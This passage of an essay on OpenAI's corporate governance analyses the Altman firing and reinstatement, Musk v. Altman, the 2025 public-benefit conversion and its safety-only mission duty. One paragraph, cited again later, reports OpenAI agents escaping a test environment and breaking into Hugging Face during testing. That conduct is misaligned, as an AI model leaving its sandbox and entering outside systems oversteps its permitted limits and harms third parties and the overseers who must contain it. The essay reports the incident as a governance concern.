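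A harder problem arose after the firing, when executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that its collapse would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied, in even more direct terms, that it would be consistent with the mission. Foley & Lardner doubted that the law lets a board favour humanity to the exclusion of investors and employees. The operating agreement largely answers that doubt for investors, because they had agreed that the mission came first. The employees could threaten to leave, but the directors did not owe them a fiduciary duty as employees.

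Toner's remark is correct in general, because OpenAI's survival is only a means to the charity's purpose. If the company were about to release a system that its directors reasonably believed would kill many people, they could close it down. Sutskever accepted that such extreme circumstances were imaginable, but said that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

The main reason to agree with him is the charity's duty to protect its assets, which the Delaware Supreme Court set out in *Oberly*. By the time of the firing, the charity had little apart from the business. It had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit after 2019, according to a January 2026 court ruling (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). The ruling also puts the partnership's profit cap above $250 billion, so for the foreseeable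 future control was worth more to the charity than any income.

A collapse would have destroyed that control but not the technology. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and the staff, who would have continued the same work for a company with no charitable purpose. It is hard to see how that would have benefited humanity, unless the directors thought the disruption would slow a dangerous project for long enough to matter, and they have given no sign that they did. WilmerHale found that they did not expect the firing to destabilise the company, so the duty to protect assets is a poor ground for challenging the firing itself. It would have been a much better ground for challenging a board that believed the staff letter and still refused to give in.

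### Taking Altman back

Reinstating Altman protected the charity's main asset, but it returned authority to a man whom the same directors had just described as an obstacle to their work. Between 17 and 21 November they learned a great deal about what the staff would do but, as far as the testimony shows, nothing to suggest that Altman was more candid than they had thought. Sutskever later said he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

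The people pressing for Altman's return also had money at stake. Employees were waiting to sell shares at the $86 billion valuation. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors who might join if Altman came back. Nadella and his colleagues vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described their input as suggestions. Directors who let an investor choose the charity's board would have given up the independence that the structure existed to protect.

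On the available evidence, the directors did not go that far. They kept D'Angelo, secured an independent review and gave up their own seats, so nobody could accuse them of seeking personal advantage. The business judgment rule protects a choice between two bad options like any other. Reinstatement was therefore lawful too. It was easier to defend than the firing as a way of protecting assets, but it is harder to reconcile with the charity's purpose. The directors had to believe that an OpenAI led by Altman, under a new board, would serve humanity better than a ruined one, and they never publicly explained how they reached that view.

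### Who could have sued

A charity's beneficiaries generally cannot sue to enforce its purpose, so enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general has authority over OpenAI because it is incorporated there, and joined the *Oberly* case on the same basis. California's attorney general has authority over charitable assets held in California. Neither sued over the firing, although both later used their position to set conditions on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Attorneys general have many charities to supervise and limited staff, and would need a strong reason to assign that staff to a dispute about a chief executive who had already been reinstated.

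Directors can also sue. California's leading case, *Holt* (1964), let trustees and others with a "special interest" in a charity sue, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to the attorney general. At OpenAI, though, the two directors on the losing side lost their seats in the same vote that removed Altman as CEO. They could have contested their own removal, but had no reason to once Altman got his job back.

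Investors could have claimed that the board had harmed the business. They would have had to show that the operating agreement didn't bar the claim and then prove a loss, which was difficult after the share sale resumed. Donors can complain about how their gifts are used, but funding AI research doesn't give them a say in who runs the laboratory.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued in August 2024. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, so OpenAI held the money for a specific purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had breached that trust by turning the organisation into a closed, profit-making business. He wanted the court to remove both men and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay $150 billion to the nonprofit, Reuters reported. The firing was used in the case only as evidence about Altman and the board.

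Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. She called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she denied OpenAI's request for summary judgment and discussed at length standing, the legal right to bring a claim.

OpenAI argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, an older summary of American trust law, supported that position by excluding the person who creates a charitable trust from those who can sue to enforce it. The third edition includes that person, and the judge held that California courts follow the third edition. She relied on an earlier case in which the court allowed a donor to sue after UCLA failed to appoint anyone qualified to the chair in heart and chest surgery that the donor had endowed.

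OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, in which a sponsor such as Fidelity legally owns the money and the donor only recommends where it goes. The judge held that Musk still had standing, because he had recommended the gifts to OpenAI and the sponsors had made them. She left for trial whether he had attached conditions to the gifts or given to OpenAI's general purposes. A gift for general purposes creates no trust, so most donors' claims would fail even under her reading.

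Her ruling is a limited guide to other cases. She applied California law to OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, because its assets and activities were in California, and a Delaware court might not do the same.

Some of the evidence the judge sent to trial was awkward for OpenAI. In 2017 Brockman wrote in private notes that he could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a type of for-profit company. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. The judge thought a jury could infer from such messages that Microsoft had knowingly assisted a breach.

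The jury did not reach those questions because it found, on 18 May 2026, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason. California allows three years for a charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk therefore had to show that he could not reasonably have discovered the alleged trust breach before August 2021. He said he had understood it only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. But Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit partnership in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

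The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). They did not decide whether a trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The antitrust part of his case was still open in May 2026, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

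Time limits on lawsuits are a particular obstacle when a charity changes gradually. Musk argued that OpenAI had moved so slowly that no single step revealed the breach. A donor who sues at the first step may be unable to show a breach, but one who waits until the change is obvious may find that the limitations period began years earlier.

### Judicial restraint without shareholders

Bainbridge objects that judicial review moves power from the board to the judge, and his objection applies fully to Altman's firing. A judge who decided whether Altman deserved to lose his job would have been choosing the head of OpenAI while knowing less about him than the directors did.

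Bainbridge's worry about weak lawsuits that companies pay to settle applies much less to a charity. Shareholder suits are a problem partly because a public company has thousands of potential plaintiffs, but a charity has very few. In *Holt*, the court let trustees sue because they are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs. Courts could therefore look more closely at a charity board's good faith, its process and its attention to the charity's purpose without encouraging a large number of lawsuits.

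OpenAI's directors faced strong outside pressure, even though the public their charity serves can't vote for directors or sell shares. Employees and Microsoft got the board's most important decision reversed in four days without going to court. By Arrow's reasoning, much of the real authority therefore lay with them. They had their own jobs, shares and contracts to protect, and the public had no comparable way to press its case. The case for closer judicial review is therefore stronger for the reinstatement than for the firing. A court could have left the choice of chief executive to the directors and still required them to show that they had considered the charity's purpose before agreeing to reinstate Altman.

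## How the 2025 conversion changed the directors' duties

Until October 2025, OpenAI's investors had agreed that the mission came before profit in every decision. Since then, the mission has had to come first only in decisions about safety and security. Investors had pushed for new terms. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, the $6.6 billion they invested in late 2024 would become debt unless OpenAI gave them ordinary shares with no cap on profits. OpenAI first proposed to leave the nonprofit as a minority shareholder without control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

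The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation. The nonprofit parent, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it, Microsoft owns about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, not from its 26% stake. Class N carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission,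 sell itself or create new shares that carry votes for directors.

Investors have one power over the board. Holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that investors could use this power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, expect it to matter little, because the Foundation would choose the replacements. Fried and Reiter are probably right about any single dispute, but a director who wants to stay on the board might still vote more cautiously.

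### The default duty to balance

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit, but assigns no weights. Fried and Reiter note that directors could give profit a weight of a third or a fifth, and the wording does not rule out nine-tenths. Latsonas (2026) observes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's courts have not yet defined the balance.

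Under the statute, a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who fail that test still rarely have to pay damages, because without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, and OpenAI Group's certificate shields directors from damages for lesser faults.

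Workers, customers and neighbours cannot sue over how directors balance competing interests, because the public benefit provisions create no duty to them. Only shareholders can sue, and in an unlisted company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in June 2026, which makes a 2% holding worth about $17 billion. Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that no reported case had enforced a Delaware company's public benefit.

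The same letter argued that the power to choose directors would not protect the mission by itself. A director elected by the nonprofit has the same duty to balance as one elected by investors. If the nonprofit fired directors for favouring profit, their successors would have the same duty and face the same facts, so they might decide the same way. Protecting the mission therefore required a change to the duty, which the attorneys general made for safety matters.

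### The exception for safety and security

OpenAI Group's certificate requires directors to "solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues, and this mission is the same as the nonprofit's. On these issues, directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests, and they cannot incur liability for obeying this rule.

The attorneys general also required the Foundation to keep its Safety and Security Committee, with its existing powers. The committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but not serve on the board.

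No public document fully defines "safety and security". Under the California memorandum, the term includes everything the committee does in its safety and security role, so the committee can apparently bring a subject under the mission-only rule by acting on it. Neither the contract that gives the committee its approval right nor the 2024 resolution that set out its powers is public. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering matters such as lobbying, where profit and the mission can conflict.

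The memorandum adds that the Foundation's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, the mission and its "public beneficiaries". This wording is closer to the Charter's "fiduciary duty to humanity" than anything in the earlier documents. But the duties apply "in accordance with Delaware law", which leaves enforcement mainly to the attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general, an elected official in a state of about a million people, as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity".

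Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its tax filing. The removal looks bad but has little legal effect, because the certificate of incorporation sets the charity's purpose and the memorandum did not change that wording.

Attorney General Kathy Jennings defended the agreement, saying it "requires primacy for safety and security". Senator Chris Coons praised it for keeping a nonprofit in control while giving the company flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Even Not For Private Gain called it a substantial improvement on the original proposal. The group also expected closer supervision in practice, because senior managers must now be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter and the company must publish a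 yearly report on its mission. It mainly regretted that the nonprofit had lost its special claim to artificial general intelligence. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude such systems.

### The withheld model under the new rules

Suppose again that the board withholds a profitable model and costs an investor $250 million. If the directors fear that the model would help people build biological weapons, they must ignore the investor's loss. Minutes showing that they expected a large profit and disregarded it would be their best evidence, as under the old operating agreement. The committee could also stop the release on its own. The investor would have to argue that the fear was a pretext for a decision unrelated to safety.

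Suppose instead that the model is safe but would replace a million call-centre workers, and the board delays its release for a year so that they can retrain. Unless the committee treats this as a safety matter, the directors must weigh the shareholders' money, the workers' interests and the mission. Minutes showing that they had considered only humanity would be proof of a breach, even though the same minutes would be proof of compliance in the weapons case. Directors who had weighed all three would almost certainly win, since a sensible person could approve a year's delay. The investor would also need allies with 2% of the shares, and might get a court order but probably not damages from the directors.

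The conversion matters more if the board releases the call-centre model. Under the old agreement, directors had to withhold the model if they believed that releasing it would do humanity more harm than good, however profitable it was. As directors of OpenAI Group, they may now release it for profit if they have weighed the harm and not every sensible person would reject their decision.

The Foundation also has more to lose from caution. Under the capped-profit structure, a delay cost the nonprofit money only if the investors' returns would otherwise have passed their cap. If a delay now takes $10 billion off the company's value, the Foundation's stake falls by $2.6 billion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant also rewards speed. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the conversion, which implies that the company was worth $500 billion. The warrant would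 pay out at a company value of roughly $5 trillion, ten times as much. The Foundation's directors are not allowed to put money before the mission, but they can sincerely believe that more money for grants would serve the mission.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year. They must serve the mission in every decision they make for the Foundation, including how it uses the Class N shares, but on the company's board they must balance the mission with the interests of shareholders and others affected by the company, except on safety and security.

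The two duties can require different votes on the same proposal. Suppose the company's board agrees to sell a large research division because the price is excellent, even though the buyer will end the division's work on medicines. That could be a lawful balance. The Foundation must then approve the sale, and its directors may consider only whether it serves the mission. Nine people who sit on both boards might therefore have to vote against a sale they had supported as company directors.

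The California memorandum requires these directors to take annual training to ensure that "their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That wording fits their duties at the Foundation but poorly describes their duties at the company, where the statute requires directors to weigh shareholders' private interests. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

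OpenAI defends the shared membership as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards should know what the company is doing, unlike the board that learned of ChatGPT's release from an employee's question. But they also review their own work. Bainbridge, following Arrow, warns that a reviewer takes power from the body under review. When nearly the same people sit on both boards, the review shifts little power and adds little accountability.

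The appointment of Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026 gave the Foundation a second director with no seat on the company's board, meeting a condition of the agreement about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano is an AI safety researcher and was one of the first trustees of the body that appoints most of the directors at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable.

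He also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, and his appointment matters most there. On the full Foundation board, he and Kolter would need four more votes for a majority to remove a company director.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data, although the public doesn't know which models were involved or why. His testimony answers part of an earlier criticism by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, October 2025).

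In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part and that the company took a week to realise its own models were responsible. OpenAI has not revealed whether the committee knew of the earlier warning signs. A rule about what directors may consider can affect only the decisions that reach them. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff of their own.

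The statute protects only disinterested directors, so outside business interests are another difficulty. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Owning OpenAI's shares does not by itself create a conflict under the statute, but a director with a substantial stake in a supplier could not rely on the statute when voting on that supplier's contract.

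### Accountability to investors and to the mission

Most critics expect the people in charge of OpenAI's mission to give way to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter think they might also do too much for the mission. Fried and Reiter use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for such people, who choose their own successors and can override investors. The only example they found before OpenAI was at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

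When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the board's chair announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. This harmed Unilever's investors. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever permanently allowed the licensee to sell the ice cream in Israel, which was the opposite of what the board wanted.

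Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's firing, which endangered the investors and ended with Altman in charge and most of the directors gone. The comparison is weaker here because it works best if the directors acted out of concern for safety. WilmerHale did not find that they did, and Fried and Reiter allow for other motives. Two cases are also weak evidence of how often such boards fail. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat the episode soon, because rivals have caught up and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They expect the risk to grow over decades as new directors join the board.

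Fried and Reiter contrast OpenAI with Hershey, the chocolate company, whose controlling trust needs profits to fund a school, so its interests are much the same as other shareholders'. Anthropic is a closer comparison because it is also a public benefit corporation and its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the board, although its investors can end the arrangement. The table shows the position as Fried and Reiter described it in May 2026.

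| | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors for the mission | The Foundation appoints all of them | The Trust appoints four of seven |
| That body's financial stake | 26% of the shares, plus a warrant | None |
| Directors' duty on safety | Mission only | Balance mission, profit and other interests |
| Investors' power to end the arrangement | None | A supermajority, of undisclosed size, can do so |

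Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's investor override a "kill switch" and favour it, though they concede that it leaves the guardians less able to protect the public. Bainbridge wants strong limits on shareholder control, and an investor vote on each release would move the decision from the board to the investors. The override fits his theory better than such a vote would, because a supermajority can only abolish the whole arrangement and cannot review particular decisions, so the board keeps more of its authority. Directors will still try not to provoke investors into using the override, and it makes them answerable only to investors.

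Andrew Muchin Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, summarised on LexBlog, raises the opposite worry. It argues that Delaware wrote its statute for ordinary businesses that take on a public purpose, to protect directors who give up some profit for that purpose. OpenAI had its mission first and added the profit motive later, so the statute now protects directors who give up some of the mission. On this argument, the limits on damages shield the decisions that most need policing, and because OpenAI's mission is so broad and its profit motive is legitimate, a court has no standard for judging how directors balance the two.

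The release of the call-centre model illustrates the first point. The safety exception addresses it where the harm would be most serious, but Goldblatt replies that commercial pressure can build up without triggering a formal check. The break-in at Hugging Face is a fair example, since it happened during testing, when there was no release to veto. Goldblatt also cites a dispute in February 2026 in which Anthropic resisted demands from the Department of Defense, while OpenAI, which has more elaborate controls, did not visibly resist them. One episode cannot show that leaders matter more than structure, but it is a reason not to rely on structure alone.

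Fried and Reiter worry about the investors and Goldblatt worries about the mission, but both concerns stem from the freedom directors have when their duty is to balance competing interests. Bainbridge's objection to stakeholder governance applies directly to that freedom. OpenAI's investors also lack some of the protections ordinary shareholders have, because they cannot vote on who joins the board and, for now, have little chance of suing.

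### A stock market listing

A public listing would make suing much easier. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a public offering but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Anthropic had filed a week earlier (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). In September, Not For Private Gain cited reports that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner, and asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive. Aguilar and Bracy want the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose the risks of charitable control before anyone buys shares.

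Once a public benefit corporation's shares trade on a national exchange, shareholders can sue over how the directors balance profit and mission if they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For OpenAI, a listing would lower the minimum from about $17 billion to $2 million. Bainbridge would expect more weak lawsuits that companies pay to settle. But shareholders could also sue to protect the mission. They can combine their holdings to reach the minimum, so a few wealthy supporters could buy $2 million of stock and, subject to the usual rules for shareholder suits, argue that the board had given humanity too little weight.
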